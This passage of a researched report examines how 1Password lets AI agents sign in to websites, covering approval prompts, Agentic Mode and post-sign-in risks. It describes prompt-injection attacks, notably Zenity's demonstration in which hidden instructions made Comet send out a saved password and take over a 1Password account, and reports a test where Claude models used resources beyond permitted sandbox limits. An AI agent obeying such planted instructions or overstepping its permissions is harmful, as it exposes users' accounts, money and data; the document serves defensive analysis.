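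With both in place, a website could tell that a request came from Browserbase and that the password was correct, but not whether the account's owner had approved the sign-in. A thief could give a stolen password to a genuine Browserbase agent, and the agent's signature would still be valid. 1Password receives the owner's approval, but Web Bot Auth doesn't pass it on to the website. Web Bot Auth is also voluntary, so an operator that wants its agents to pass as people can leave the signature out.

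### A passkey for agents

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes a way for a website to check the agent and its owner's permission together. Each agent would get something like its own passkey. Ganesan, an independent researcher, designed the method mainly for coding agents, which often use API keys and similar secrets that other programs on the same computer can read.

A separate program called the authenticator sets up an agent by creating a key pair for one website. It keeps the private key in secure hardware, where neither the AI model nor any other program can copy it. The user then signs a "mandate" with their own passkey. The mandate lists the websites the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The website stores the agent's public key alongside the user's account and can cancel that key without affecting the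 user's own login.

When the agent signs in, the website sends a random challenge. The authenticator checks the mandate, then signs the challenge together with the website's address, the requested action and a counter that rises with every use. If the counter does not rise, the website treats the key as cloned and cancels it. For a high-risk action, the user also signs that exact action with a passkey, which they can do on a phone. The website then gives the agent a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

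The software that runs the agent takes the website's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose it. If a lookalike site fools the model, the model still can't get a signature that works on the real site. Passkeys protect people in the same way, because the browser supplies the address.

Nobody has yet tested how well this works. Ganesan hasn't built a full version, has no measurements of its speed or ease of use, and describes the security analysis as informal. In the paper, Ganesan considers five security incidents from 2025 and 2026 and concludes that the design would have blocked three and contained the other two. This is weak evidence because Ganesan chose the incidents and judged the outcomes.

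On ordinary computers, the design also has the weakness that Culea describes. Secure hardware can stop a thief from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the hardware to sign. Websites would have to add support for the design, whereas 1Password can fill in a password on a site that has done nothing to support agents.

Ganesan accepts that an agent misled by a web page could still do harm within its mandate. In the internet-plan example, a mandate limited to comparison sites would stop Claude from signing in to the user's email. But if the user had included email for another purpose, Claude would be able to sign in.

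## What the user approves

A genuine agent can ask for the wrong login, so 1Password shows the account's owner the login in an approval prompt, and the owner decides whether the agent may use it. 1Password has documented this prompt thoroughly for 1Password for Claude, more briefly for the Browserbase integration, and only in outline for 1Password for Agents.

### The approval prompt

When Claude needs to sign in, 1Password's desktop app on the same Mac shows a prompt. It lists the access Claude is requesting, with the matching item already selected. A user with several logins for the website can pick another from a menu beside the suggestion, or search for an item that 1Password didn't suggest. According to 1Password, the user can also add more items or deny the request. The prompt pictured in Cohen and Culea's July launch post reads "Allow 1Password to fill in Claude" and asks for Touch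 ID, the Mac's fingerprint reader.

The prompt's position outside the web page matters because Claude is operating the browser at that moment and could click an "Approve" button on the page. The fingerprint adds a second barrier, because even an agent that could click in other apps would need a person to touch the sensor.

nils (2026), in *Feature request*, a post on 1Password's community forum, describes what can go wrong when the agent can reach the prompt. The engineers at nils's company use 1Password's command-line tool, called op, to give passwords and keys to maintenance scripts, which AI coding agents increasingly write and run. 1Password's prompt for that tool didn't name the secret, so the team wrote its own dialog that did. But the dialog's code was in the same project that the agent was editing. The agent could have changed the name on display while requesting a different secret,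 or skipped the dialog and called 1Password directly. nils concluded that only 1Password's own prompt was out of the agent's reach.

With Browserbase, the agent's browser runs on a remote server, but the prompt still appears in the desktop app on the user's computer. The user confirms the same way they unlock 1Password, for example with Touch ID on a Mac or Windows Hello on a PC. If the app is locked, the request stalls. When Browserbase shows a warning about a slow request, 1Password advises users to first check whether the app is locked.

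1Password illustrates the process with an assistant called Ora that is trying to buy something on Amazon. Ora first says in the chat that it needs the account, and 1Password then shows the user a request to approve or deny. TechRadar reports that the user responds on a "trusted device".

### The agent's stated reason

1Password treats the reason Claude gives, like the rest of the request, as an "untrusted claim". It uses the claim to look for matching items and shows it to the user, but nothing Claude writes in the request can release a password.

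1Password displays Claude's words as plain text to make it harder to deceive users with formatting. Suppose a malicious web page gets Claude to give "Verified by 1Password: safe to approve" as its reason. With the right colors and a green tick, that sentence might look like part of 1Password's own interface.

The agent's wording can still mislead the user. An agent could write that check-in closes in four minutes, and a hurried user might approve without looking at the login underneath. 1Password can't check this claim because it would have to know what the user asked for, what Claude has read since, and what the airline's website actually shows.

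If 1Password left out the agent's reason, an honest agent couldn't explain an unexpected request. For example, an agent booking a hotel might need to sign in to the user's email because the hotel has sent a confirmation link there. Three users who replied to nils's post wanted the command-line prompt to show the agent's reason too, but clearly separated from the details that 1Password itself supplies.

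### How far an approval reaches

The user approves particular items for one agent session. 1Password releases only those items to that session, and only until it ends. A new session starts with no approvals, even if the user approved the same login an hour earlier.

1Password and Anthropic also describe access as limited to the current task. This is slightly different from limiting it to a session, because Claude's app determines when a new session starts. A user who asks Claude to check them in for a flight and then, in the same chat, to find a hotel would probably consider these two tasks. The airline login may still be available during the hotel search, depending on how Claude's app divides the work into sessions.

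The user also doesn't approve each action. Once Claude has signed in to the airline, 1Password won't prompt the user again before Claude changes a seat or cancels the flight. In a blog post about agents in companies, 1Password describes a stricter approach called continuous authorization, which checks permission at every step of an agent's work, not just at the start of a session. 1Password for Claude falls between the two, because it prompts the user whenever Claude requests access to more logins but doesn't check the steps in between.

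Reports differ on whether one approval can cover several websites. ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* says that Claude can work across multiple sites in one task without a request for credentials at each step, and Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* says much the same. But Anthropic tells its customers that 1Password shows them a request each time Claude needs a login during a task.

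1Password's security article explains most of how approval works for Claude. A user can add several items to one approval, and Claude can use all of them until the session ends, so one fingerprint scan can cover an airline, a hotel and a car rental company. If the user approves only the airline, Claude has to ask again when it reaches the hotel's sign-in page. If an item has several websites saved in it, approving the item covers them all.

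The user probably doesn't have to approve a second sign-in to the same website. 1Password doesn't say so directly, but its browser extension keeps the approved item after the first sign-in, which would serve little purpose if every later sign-in needed another approval. Claude could therefore sign in again when the user isn't expecting it.

The Browserbase integration is stricter and prompts the user for every autofill request. For a second sign-in during the same task, the user may also have to click a button in Director, Browserbase's agent, before the prompt appears.

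1Password for Agents doesn't seem to have a single rule for how often the user must approve access. Punto Informatico's *1Password for Agents: l'AI accede agli account senza password* reports that every access request brings a new notification. the-geek.ru's *1Password открыл ИИ-агентам доступ к аккаунтам без передачи паролей* reports that agents can work on several websites without repeated requests. The second report may describe the Claude product instead, because it closely follows what Engadget wrote about that product in July. Engadget also reused a sentence from its July article, word for word, when it explained in October how long access lasts. 1Password says the frequency depends on the agent, so both reports could be true of different agents.

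### Checking in for a flight

Suppose a user asks Claude to check in for tomorrow's flight and choose a window seat. Claude goes to the airline's sign-in page and asks 1Password for the login, giving "to check in" as its reason. The user has a personal and a work account with the airline, and 1Password has selected the personal one. The ticket is on the work account, so the user switches to that login and touches the fingerprint sensor. 1Password fills in the form, and Claude goes on to the seat map.

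The prompt was useful here because the user noticed the wrong account before Claude signed in to it. The user could also have refused the sign-in, since many airlines let passengers check in with a booking reference and a surname, which give access to one trip rather than a whole account. The prompt is a good time to consider this alternative, but the user has to know it exists.

Now suppose Claude read a travel forum on the way and picked up hidden instructions to transfer the user's air miles to a stranger. The transfer requires the same login on the same genuine website, and Claude can still give "to check in" as its reason, so the user would see exactly the same prompt.

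| What the user wants to know | Where the answer comes from | How far the user can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Which app is asking | 1Password, which checked the app's signature during pairing | Well, unless someone has compromised the app |
| Which login the agent will be able to use | The user's own vault | Fully, because 1Password releases only the selected items |
| Where 1Password will fill it in | The websites saved in the item | Well, if the saved address is correct |
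| Why the agent wants it | The agent | Only as far as the user trusts the agent |
| What made the agent ask | The chat or the browser, if the user looks there | Partly, because hidden instructions may not be visible |
| What the agent will do once signed in | Nobody can know for certain in advance | Not at all |

So the prompt protects the user well against an agent using the wrong login, but does little to stop it from using the right login for the wrong purpose. If the forum's instructions had sent Claude to the user's bank, the bank's name in the prompt would have alerted the user. A request for an email login would be harder to judge, because airlines send booking references and security codes by email, and an agent checking someone in could have a good reason to read them.

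### Do people read the prompts?

Approval protects users from a misled agent if they read the prompt, know enough to judge it, and refuse when something is wrong. Even if they do none of this, the agent can't use a login when nobody is there to approve it, which is useful, particularly at night. But 1Password promises more than that when it says that the user stays in control.

The best figures on whether people read such prompts come from coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and someone who studied every one might also approve nearly all of them. But people have little reason to keep reading requests that they should almost always approve, and Anthropic itself warned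 that users stop paying close attention.

In February 2026, Anthropic also published a study of how Claude Code users' habits change with experience. New users let the agent work without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Some of them may have stopped approving each step in advance and started watching for trouble instead. The study was observational, so the people who stayed for 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

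Watching an agent for trouble works reasonably well in programming, where the user can often undo a bad change, but less well for sign-ins, because the agent may do something irreversible before the user notices.

However, Claude Code's users may answer dozens of requests in an afternoon, while someone whose agent books a trip may see only two or three from 1Password. People are more likely to read a prompt that appears rarely, so the comparison probably makes 1Password's prompts look worse than they are for occasional use. The comparison becomes fairer as people give agents more work, especially with Browserbase, where every autofill needs its own approval.

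1Password's customers have complained about too many prompts before. In *Support a shared session across terminals?*, Ryan_Parman (2022) described restarting a computer and getting 10 to 40 prompts in quick succession, one for each open terminal session. Users are unlikely to read the fortieth prompt as carefully as the first. A 1Password employee replied by pointing to a new setting that prompted users once per application, which reduced the number of prompts by making each approval cover more.

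Some people avoid approval prompts by giving agents permanent access. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports research by 1Password in which 40% of developers said they grant agents persistent access to systems or credentials. 1Password sells tools to reduce such access, so it has an interest in the figure, and the figure doesn't measure how carefully the other 60% answer prompts. Still, it suggests that many people who understand the technology would rather not be asked for approval.

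### Kovyrin's objection

A user can read an entire prompt and still not know what they are approving. Oleksiy Kovyrin, a software developer who runs several coding agents at once, describes this problem in *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents* (2026). Kovyrin found that a fingerprint check worked well with one command in one terminal, because it was obvious why the prompt had appeared. With many agents working in the background, it was no longer clear which agent was requesting secrets, which ones, why, or which command would receive them. The fingerprint still proved that Kovyrin was at the computer, but Kovyrin had no basis for deciding whether to approve the request.

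Other customers reported the same problem in 2026. nils saw only the message "Allow Code to get CLI access", where "Code" was the program running the terminal. Approving it gave every process in that terminal access to every item in the account until 1Password locked, the approval timed out or the user signed out. One person who replied had several chats open with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and couldn't tell which one had triggered the prompt. That user pointed out that the prompt looked the same for reading a key for Google's search statistics and for reading the one-time codes for an Amazon cloud account, although these are very different requests. bep (2026) described a similar experience with Claude's command-line version in *Add some more context to the Touch ID modal*. A 1Password employee agreed there that more context would help users make informed decisions, and passed the request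 on.

These complaints are about the command-line tool, and 1Password for Claude already addresses most of them. Its prompt names the app and the item and includes the agent's reason, and approval releases only the selected items. But 1Password doesn't mention showing which Claude chat the request came from. A user running several tasks at once could expect one to ask for the airline login and easily approve a request from another, giving the login to a session that doesn't need it.

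### Would better prompts help?

To improve the approval prompt, Kovyrin built Agent Secret, a free Mac program that sits between coding agents and 1Password. An agent has to name the command to run, the secrets the command needs and the reason for the request. The program shows this to the user, along with the folder where the command will run and the 1Password account that holds the secrets. If the user approves, only that command receives the secrets.

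Kovyrin's team has used the program every day for months, with dozens of approvals on busy days. Kovyrin came to treat the prompts as short progress reports. Sometimes a request was the first sign that an agent was about to do something unintended, and Kovyrin could refuse it and redirect the agent before it received the secret. This supports the idea that people can judge a request when they know what it is for. However, it is only Kovyrin's opinion of a tool Kovyrin designed, and there is no count of how many requests were refused or how many mistakes were missed.

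The approach suits programming better than websites. An experienced developer can often tell what a command will do, because it does a fairly specific job, such as previewing changes to a company's web addresses. Signing in to an airline's website is only the first step of a task. 1Password could add the name of the chat and the user's original instruction to its prompt, which would help when several tasks are running at once, but it couldn't add a reliable list of what the agent will do after signing in.

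There is better evidence that companies can reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. Sandboxing confines Claude Code to certain folders and internet addresses and lets it work there without asking. Anthropic did not measure whether people paid more attention to the prompts that remained.

Researchers could measure what share of wrong requests people refuse by having them supervise an agent for a few days, mixing a small number of wrong requests in with the ordinary ones, and varying how much the prompts explain. 1Password's documentation doesn't give this figure for any of the three products.

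Refusing may be the hardest part, even for a user who has noticed a problem. The request comes from the user's own agent, which has usually been right before, and saying no means the check-in doesn't happen. Any harm from saying yes is uncertain and would come later. A prompt could make refusal easier by offering a third choice, such as a button that asks the agent to explain the request or to try without signing in. 1Password offers a limited version of this by letting the user choose a different login.

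Fewer prompts can also mean broader approvals, as with the setting that asked once per application. A business customer who replied to nils argued that even a prompt that names the item solves little if approval opens the whole account, and wanted each approval to cover one item for a short time. 1Password for Claude limits the items, but an approved login can remain available for up to nine hours, compared with ten minutes in Kovyrin's sample settings for Agent Secret.

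## How the rest of the vault is kept from the agent

1Password's approval prompt controls which logins the software fills in for an agent, but an agent might also get logins on its own. An agent that operates the user's own browser can click, type and read the screen. If that browser has an unlocked 1Password extension, the agent may be able to use it as the user would and look up all the other passwords, in which case hiding one achieves little.

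1Password designed the extension assuming a person would operate it. The extension never autofills without the user's input, even when only one login matches, which 1Password describes as a protection against phishing. Its menus sit in a separate frame, so scripts on a web page can't read them. But an agent can operate the browser from outside the page, as a person does, and its click may count as the user's input. 1Password says the extension "assumes that you trust your web browser", but a browser is harder to trust when the AI model operating it can be misled by a stranger's text.

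Unwanted clicks were already a problem before agents. In August 2025, 1Password published an advisory on clickjacking, in which a malicious page tricks a person into clicking something they can't see. Such a page could trigger autofill, but 1Password said the attacker couldn't get the login without also compromising a website that matched it. An agent could get the login more easily because it can often read the page where the login appears.

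### The attack on Comet

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with 1Password that brought 1Password's extension to Comet. Researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, then tested the two together. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes two demonstrations in which a user asked Comet to handle a meeting invitation that contained hidden instructions.

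In the first, Comet opened the user's vault on 1Password's website and sent a saved username and password to the researchers. In the second, it changed the 1Password account's password and sent the researchers everything they needed to take over the account. Both times, Comet gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

The account takeover is much more serious than the loss of one login. To sign in on a new device, 1Password normally requires both the account password and the Secret Key, a code created on the user's own device, so a thief with only the password can't get in. Comet could supply both because it was already signed in as the owner.

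*Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) gives 1Password's account of the risk. A user may be affected if their AI browser or assistant can navigate by itself and reads material from outside their control, such as emails or shared documents, while the extension is unlocked.

1Password's default settings made the last condition easy to meet. Zenity Labs found that the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours. While unlocked, it also signed the browser in to 1Password.com automatically. This saves people from retyping their account password when they open the vault on the web, but it also let Comet open the vault without that password.

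According to Hall and Sen, an assistant in this position could view and edit items, open account pages, change settings and trigger autofill. They also list several limits:

- 1Password fills in a login only on a website that matches the item.
- The extension gives access to one item at a time and has no command to export the whole vault.
- Credit cards and contact details need a confirmation that a web page can't hide or cover.
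- Nobody can use the extension while it's locked.

Most of these limits apply to the extension, whereas Comet read the password on 1Password's website. Site matching keeps a password off the wrong site, but the web vault shows passwords to anyone signed in. The lack of an export command also matters little once an attacker has taken over the account.

On 30 January 2026, 1Password added an option to turn off automatic sign-in to its website and a policy that lets companies manage the setting for their staff. Hall and Sen also advise users to lock the extension when browsing untrusted content and to consider having it lock itself sooner. Perplexity followed on 13 February with better detection of prompt injection, stricter confirmation of sensitive actions, and a way to block the agent from chosen websites. Zenity Labs' analysis suggests that these measures, and some older ones, would have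 had quite different effects from one another.

| Measure | Stops the agent reading the vault? | Stops the account takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off automatic sign-in and requiring confirmation before every fill | Yes | Yes |
| Barring Comet's agent from 1Password's website | Yes | Yes |
| Requiring a second proof of identity to sign in to 1Password | No | Yes, because the attacker can't sign in with the new password |
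| Signing in to 1Password through an employer's single sign-on | No | Yes, because changing the password needs an administrator's approval |

None of the measures in the table was on by default when Zenity Labs published its findings.

### Whether the default was a weakness

1Password maintains that nobody bypassed its security. Hall and Sen write that the attack didn't break the encryption, the sign-in system or the design of the vault, and that the extension did only what a signed-in user could do. 1Password had reached a similar view by 24 November 2025, three weeks after Zenity reported the problem. According to Zenity, 1Password also said the root cause was how Perplexity's browser carries out actions.

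Zenity agrees with much of this. It says that the attack needed no software flaw and that 1Password was one example of a wider problem. Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, called the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems".

Independent research supports this. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports working attacks on several agentic browsers, which it doesn't name because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops a page on one website from reading pages on another. An agent that reads one site and acts on another can carry information between them despite this policy, so Trail of Bits recommends extending it to cover agents.

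Zenity Labs disagrees with 1Password about the defaults. The mitigations are opt-in, so automatic sign-in and the long unlocked period stayed on for everyone who didn't change them, including people who had never heard of the risk. The Decoder also reported that the default configuration was still exposed.

The disagreement is about what the extension should guarantee. It worked correctly if it only has to act within a signed-in session. But if it should open the vault only when the owner wants it open, automatic sign-in was a weakness, because it worked the same way for the owner and for a misled agent. The second standard seems fairer here, since 1Password had just partnered with the maker of a browser that an AI model can operate. Perplexity's browser let the hidden instructions take effect, but 1Password's default made the damage much worse.

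The default is still defensible because many customers don't use an AI browser, and turning off automatic sign-in for everyone would have inconvenienced them for no benefit. It would also have made people type their account password more often, giving fake pages more chances to collect it. It would be better for the extension to behave differently when an agent is in control.

In a separate advisory, 1Password later acknowledged another weakness in automatic sign-in. The extension would give sign-in details to any page on 1Password's own domains, including some marketing pages hosted on other companies' platforms. 1Password called this "wider than necessary" and said that it had restricted the feature to the pages that need it and that there had been no real attack. The problem didn't involve agents, but it weakens the argument that the feature's original limits were the right ones.

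### Agentic Mode

1Password released Agentic Mode on 16 July 2026, together with 1Password for Claude. The mode hides the 1Password browser extension's controls while an agent operates the browser. Cohen and Culea explain that without it, an agent could try to use the extension.

The mode starts automatically when Claude takes control of the browser, even if the user has never connected Claude to 1Password. The extension removes its autofill suggestions, save-password prompts, and notifications from the page so that the agent can't click them. Claude can then use only the logins and one-time codes that the user has approved for the task. According to 1Password, the mode ends when the agent session ends or the tab closes.

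Agentic Mode also restricts the user. 1Password says that while the mode is active, people can't interact with the extension or use it to sign in to other websites until they close the group of tabs that Claude is using. This seems somewhat inconsistent with the company's security article, which says the mode applies only to the tab the agent controls. Perhaps the extension hides its suggestions only in that tab but blocks its pop-up throughout the browser.

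SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic’s Claude* (2026) reports that users can switch the mode off at any time, and Anthropic says they can open the extension to cancel the current task. The agent must not be able to do the same. The extension's pop-up opens from the browser's toolbar, outside the web page, so an agent that can operate only web pages probably can't reach it.

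This works only if the extension detects that an agent is in control. Cohen and Culea say the mode starts for a "compatible" agent and supports agents besides Claude, but they don't name the others or explain how the extension detects one. An undetected agent would presumably still have all the usual buttons, so people who use other AI browsers still need the precautions from January.

It's also unclear whether Agentic Mode blocks automatic sign-in. Cohen and Culea write that the rest of the vault "stays out of reach", which implies that it does. But 1Password's detailed description covers only what the extension displays on the page. Automatic sign-in doesn't depend on a visible button, because the page at 1Password.com requests the sign-in details by sending the extension a message.

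If the user is already signed in to 1Password.com, the agent may not need the extension to reach the vault, because the browser has a cookie for the site. Anyone who lets an agent work in their own browser would be wise to turn off automatic sign-in and sign out of 1Password.com first.

### When the browser is somewhere else

1Password documents Agentic Mode for agents that control a browser on the user's own computer. For 1Password for Agents, the company promises more generally that connecting an agent doesn't open the whole vault and that the user can disconnect the agent at any time, according to Mynavi News. Clubic mentions that the vault is locked only when describing the Claude product. Agents like dots work in a remote browser, where the user's own extension isn't present, so Agentic Mode may well have no role with them.

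In the Browserbase integration, the copy of the extension in the remote browser receives only the approved item. The other passwords never leave the user's computer, so a misled agent couldn't find them even if it searched the whole remote browser. 1Password says Browserbase can't modify anything in the vault.

This is stronger protection than Agentic Mode, which hides the controls of a vault that the extension can still open. 1Password for Agents seems likely to use the stronger approach for agents with remote browsers. If it does, the attack on Comet wouldn't succeed against those agents in the same form.

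The user could still undo this protection by approving the wrong item. A vault can contain the login for the 1Password account itself, and an agent signed in to that account could read everything in it. A remote browser would normally need the Secret Key too, since 1Password would treat it as a new device. Even so, users should refuse any request for this login, since it's hard to think of an errand that requires it. 1Password could prevent the mistake by never offering that item to an agent.

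Some of the agents that 1Password plans to support may run on the user's own computer. 1Password has named Perplexity as a partner, and if that integration includes Comet, the agent and the extension will again share a browser. A remote browser also protects the vault only from the agent that uses it, so somebody who connects a dot to 1Password and also uses Comet at home still has to think about Comet's settings.

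### If the computer itself is compromised

Malware on the user's computer can get around these protections without tricking the agent. Writing for 1Password, Barker (2024) says in *How 1Password protects information on your devices (and when it can’t)* that no password manager can protect secrets on a fully compromised device.

How much an attacker can take depends largely on whether 1Password is locked. While it's locked, the vault is encrypted, and even someone with administrative control of the computer can't read it. The account password needed to decrypt it is normally only in the owner's head. (Accounts that unlock with a passkey or an employer's single sign-on rely on the device's own security instead.)

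1Password is much easier to attack once the owner unlocks it. auriOrient (2026), in *Security Model of Unlocked 1Password Desktop App in Offline Mode (Passkey-Specific Attack)*, asked about an attacker with full control of a Windows PC. A 1Password employee replied by quoting the company's security white paper, which says that malware able to inspect the computer's memory can extract secrets from the unlocked app. Locking the app helps only until the owner next unlocks it, because the malware can remain on the computer until then.

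Malware that has only the user's permissions is less powerful. Barker says 1Password can stop it from attacking the unlocked app on macOS, iOS, Android and some versions of Linux, while Windows users also need anti-malware software. But the malware can still show the user a fake copy of 1Password.

Coding agents are often in a similar position, because they run commands with their owner's permissions. If hidden instructions lead an agent to install a malicious program, Agentic Mode won't help, since the program runs outside the browser.

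A remote browser doesn't remove this risk, because the user's device still holds the vault and shows the approval prompts. Malware can also exploit the connection between the desktop app and the browser, so 1Password's *DEF CON 2024 Disclosure* describes a setting that lets worried Mac users turn that connection off. Users who do so can't use 1Password for Claude or pair with Browserbase, because both need the connection.

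## What the agent can do once it is signed in

Approving a single login usually gives the agent access to the whole account, even if it can't use anything else in the vault. A shop's sign-in form has fields for a username, a password and perhaps a one-time code, but none for limiting a visitor to viewing old orders without placing new ones. The shop treats anyone who enters the correct credentials as the account holder.

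### What a password sign-in opens

After checking the password, the website starts a signed-in session and gives the browser a cookie containing a long random identifier. The browser sends the cookie with every later request, and the website uses the identifier to look up the account. An ordinary cookie doesn't record that an AI agent asked for the sign-in, or which task the owner had in mind.

The cookie is itself a credential, because someone who copies it can often enter the account from another computer, without the password or a one-time code, until the session ends. Websites can mark a cookie so that scripts on the page can't read it, and some detect when it is used on a new device. 1Password doesn't mention cookies in its security article on the Claude product.

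1Password lists "the agent acts inside the signed-in session" as an accepted risk of 1Password for Claude. Its guarantees cover how it stores, releases and fills in credentials. It leaves the agent's behavior on the website to the agent product's own safeguards, which for Claude are Anthropic's.

travis.media's *Is 1Password for Claude Safe?* draws the practical consequence that 1Password doesn't stand between Claude and the user's emails, bank transfers or "delete account" button. Whatever Claude reads behind the login also enters the model's context. The design keeps a password out of the conversation, but not the contents of an inbox.

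### When the approval ends and the session doesn't

As travis.media points out, the nine-hour limit in the Claude product applies only to 1Password's copy of an approved login. The agent stays signed in to the website for as long as a person would, which may be a few idle minutes at a bank or months at a shop.

Suppose a user approves a shop login on Monday so that Claude can track a parcel. On Thursday the user asks Claude, in a new task, to compare headphones at the same shop. The cookie is still in the browser, so the shop opens with the user already signed in. Claude never reaches a sign-in page, so it doesn't ask 1Password for anything, and it can place an order without the user approving any access that day. 1Password's statement that the product has "no standing approvals" is true of the password, but a long-lived cookie has much the same effect as a standing approval for that website.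 The effect is the same whether Claude or the user originally signed in.

An agent with a remote browser stays signed in between tasks only if the company running the browser keeps its cookies. If the company deletes them, every task needs a new sign-in and another approval. Keeping them is more convenient, but leaves a signed-in browser on a server that the user can't reach. In its press release for 1Password for Agents, 1Password doesn't say whether its partners keep the cookies.

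Disconnecting an agent from 1Password stops new sign-ins but presumably doesn't end existing sessions, because only the website can cancel the cookie it issued. Signing out is the dependable way to end the access, since a well-built site then rejects every copy of that cookie. Closing the tab doesn't end the session, and deleting the cookie removes it from only one browser, so a copy elsewhere may still work. Many large websites list the devices signed in to an account and offer a button to sign them all out, which is the easiest method when the agent's browser is running somewhere else. Changing the password ends other sessions on many sites, but not all.

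A user can also tell the agent to sign out as the last step of each task. This closes sessions that might otherwise be forgotten, but it doesn't help if the agent crashes halfway or follows somebody else's instructions. Signing out would be more reliable if the software around the model did it automatically.

With 1Password for Claude, 1Password records every approved release of a login in the account's item usage history, so a user can look up which logins an agent received and sign out of those websites. The history doesn't show what the agent did once it was signed in.

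### "Permanent access to everything behind the account"

At the launch, Aashish Tripathi said that an agent should be able to do its job without "permanent access to everything behind the account", referring to both how long the access lasts and how much it covers. Tripathi added that 1Password provides the layer that makes this possible.

1Password for Agents does a lot to limit how long an agent can access an account. An agent that never had the password can't sign in again by itself once the session ends, so its access depends on the session cookie.

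1Password can limit which accounts an agent signs in to, but not what the agent does inside them. It can let an agent into the shop and keep it out of the bank, but it can't restrict the agent to the shop's order history. Tripathi's sentence is therefore fair if the emphasis is on "permanent", but a reader who takes it to mean that the agent gets only the access its job requires will expect more than the product can do. The website has to set those limits, for example by issuing tokens that allow only certain actions.

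In a blog post about OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that people install on their own computers, 1Password similarly criticized the industry for treating agents like ordinary apps, with a consent screen, a one-time approval and a set of scopes (a list of what the app may do). Filling in a password for an agent lets the user approve the sign-in, but doesn't even set scopes.

The same post describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on a main laptop, became alarmed at how much it could access, and moved it to a separate Mac mini with its own email address and 1Password account, like a new employee. This limits the agent by limiting what its accounts contain. Some people could do the same at a shop by opening a second account with no saved card or order history. A second account won't help when the task concerns something in the main account, such as a parcel already on its way.

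### Four things that can go wrong at a shop

Suppose a user asks an agent to check when a parcel will arrive and to reorder printer ink, and approves the shop login for that purpose. Once signed in, the agent can take any of the actions below in a few clicks.

| What the agent does | Does hiding the password help? | What else could stop it or limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reads old orders and passes the details on | No | The agent maker's checks on what the agent sends out |
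| Buys the wrong item | No | A confirmation before payment, a spending limit, no saved card |
| Changes the delivery address | Only if the shop asks for the password again | A shop that asks for the card number again before sending to a new address |
| Changes the recovery email | Only if the shop asks for the password again | A confirmation on the owner's phone, a warning sent to the old address |

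travis.media considers reading behind a login low risk compared with sending, buying or deleting. That seems right only while the information stays where it is. An order history can reveal a home address, a medical condition or when a family is away. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. A browser agent nearly always has a way to send data out, because simply opening a web address can transmit whatever text the address contains.

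The instructions to do so may come from a skill, an add-on package of instructions that teaches an agent a task, rather than from a web page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 44% of the skills the security company Ox Security flagged as suspicious contained instructions to send data out. That figure doesn't describe skills in general.

An agent can buy the wrong item even when no attacker is involved. In its launch coverage, Engadget warned that agents could make ordering errors or book the wrong vacation with no option to cancel. An agent might order ink for the user's old printer, or find the right cartridge out of stock and sign the user up for a subscription instead.

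A test of Claude models gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes Siren, in which Anthropic gave six models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and checked whether they used resources outside the permitted area to finish. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models ranged from 0.6% to 1.6%. Nobody tricked the models into this, but they ran without the safeguards of the finished products and the test didn't involve shopping, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an agent oversteps in a real account. According to Exame, Anthropic states in its documentation for managed agents that a model's behavior is not a security control, and that an agent may try another route on an outside website after being blocked.

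An attacker can also cause a bad purchase without giving the agent any instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) lists malicious data as a separate kind of attack from prompt injection. A mild example would be a false "fits all printers" claim in a product listing. A filter that looks for hidden commands would probably miss it because it reads like any other product description.

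Money is easier to protect than information. 1Password for Claude doesn't fill in payment cards, so if the user removes the saved card from their shop account, the agent can add items to the basket but can't pay. A card with a low spending limit caps the loss from a wrong purchase but doesn't prevent one. Requiring the user's confirmation before payment works better than either, provided the user checks the item as well as the price.

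If the agent changes the default delivery address, the next parcel may go to a stranger, even if the owner places that order personally weeks later. Signing the agent out doesn't restore the old address.

Changing the recovery email is the most serious case, and travis.media uses it to illustrate prompt injection. A hidden instruction tells the agent to open the account settings and replace the recovery email with a stranger's address. The stranger then requests a password reset from the shop, receives the link, and sets a new password, which locks the owner out even though nobody learned the original one.

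Hiding the password can help here if the shop asks for the current password before it changes such a setting. An agent that had the password would type it in, but one that uses 1Password has to request it. In the Browserbase integration, that request brings up a new approval prompt. With Claude, the earlier approval may still cover it, because the settings page belongs to the same website. 1Password doesn't say whether it treats a "confirm your password" box as a sign-in form.

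A second confirmation protects the account best when it reaches the owner through a channel the agent can't use. A one-time code from the same vault item is a weak check because 1Password fills in those codes too. A code sent by email is no better if the agent is also signed in to the inbox. A confirmation in an app on the owner's phone avoids both problems. The inbox also needs special care because it receives the password reset links for most of the owner's other accounts. travis.media advises against letting Claude use a primary email account or a bank account unsupervised.

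### How often prompt injection succeeds

Kim and colleagues say web agents are especially exposed to hidden instructions because they process arbitrary web content. The risk to a signed-in account depends on how often such attacks work.

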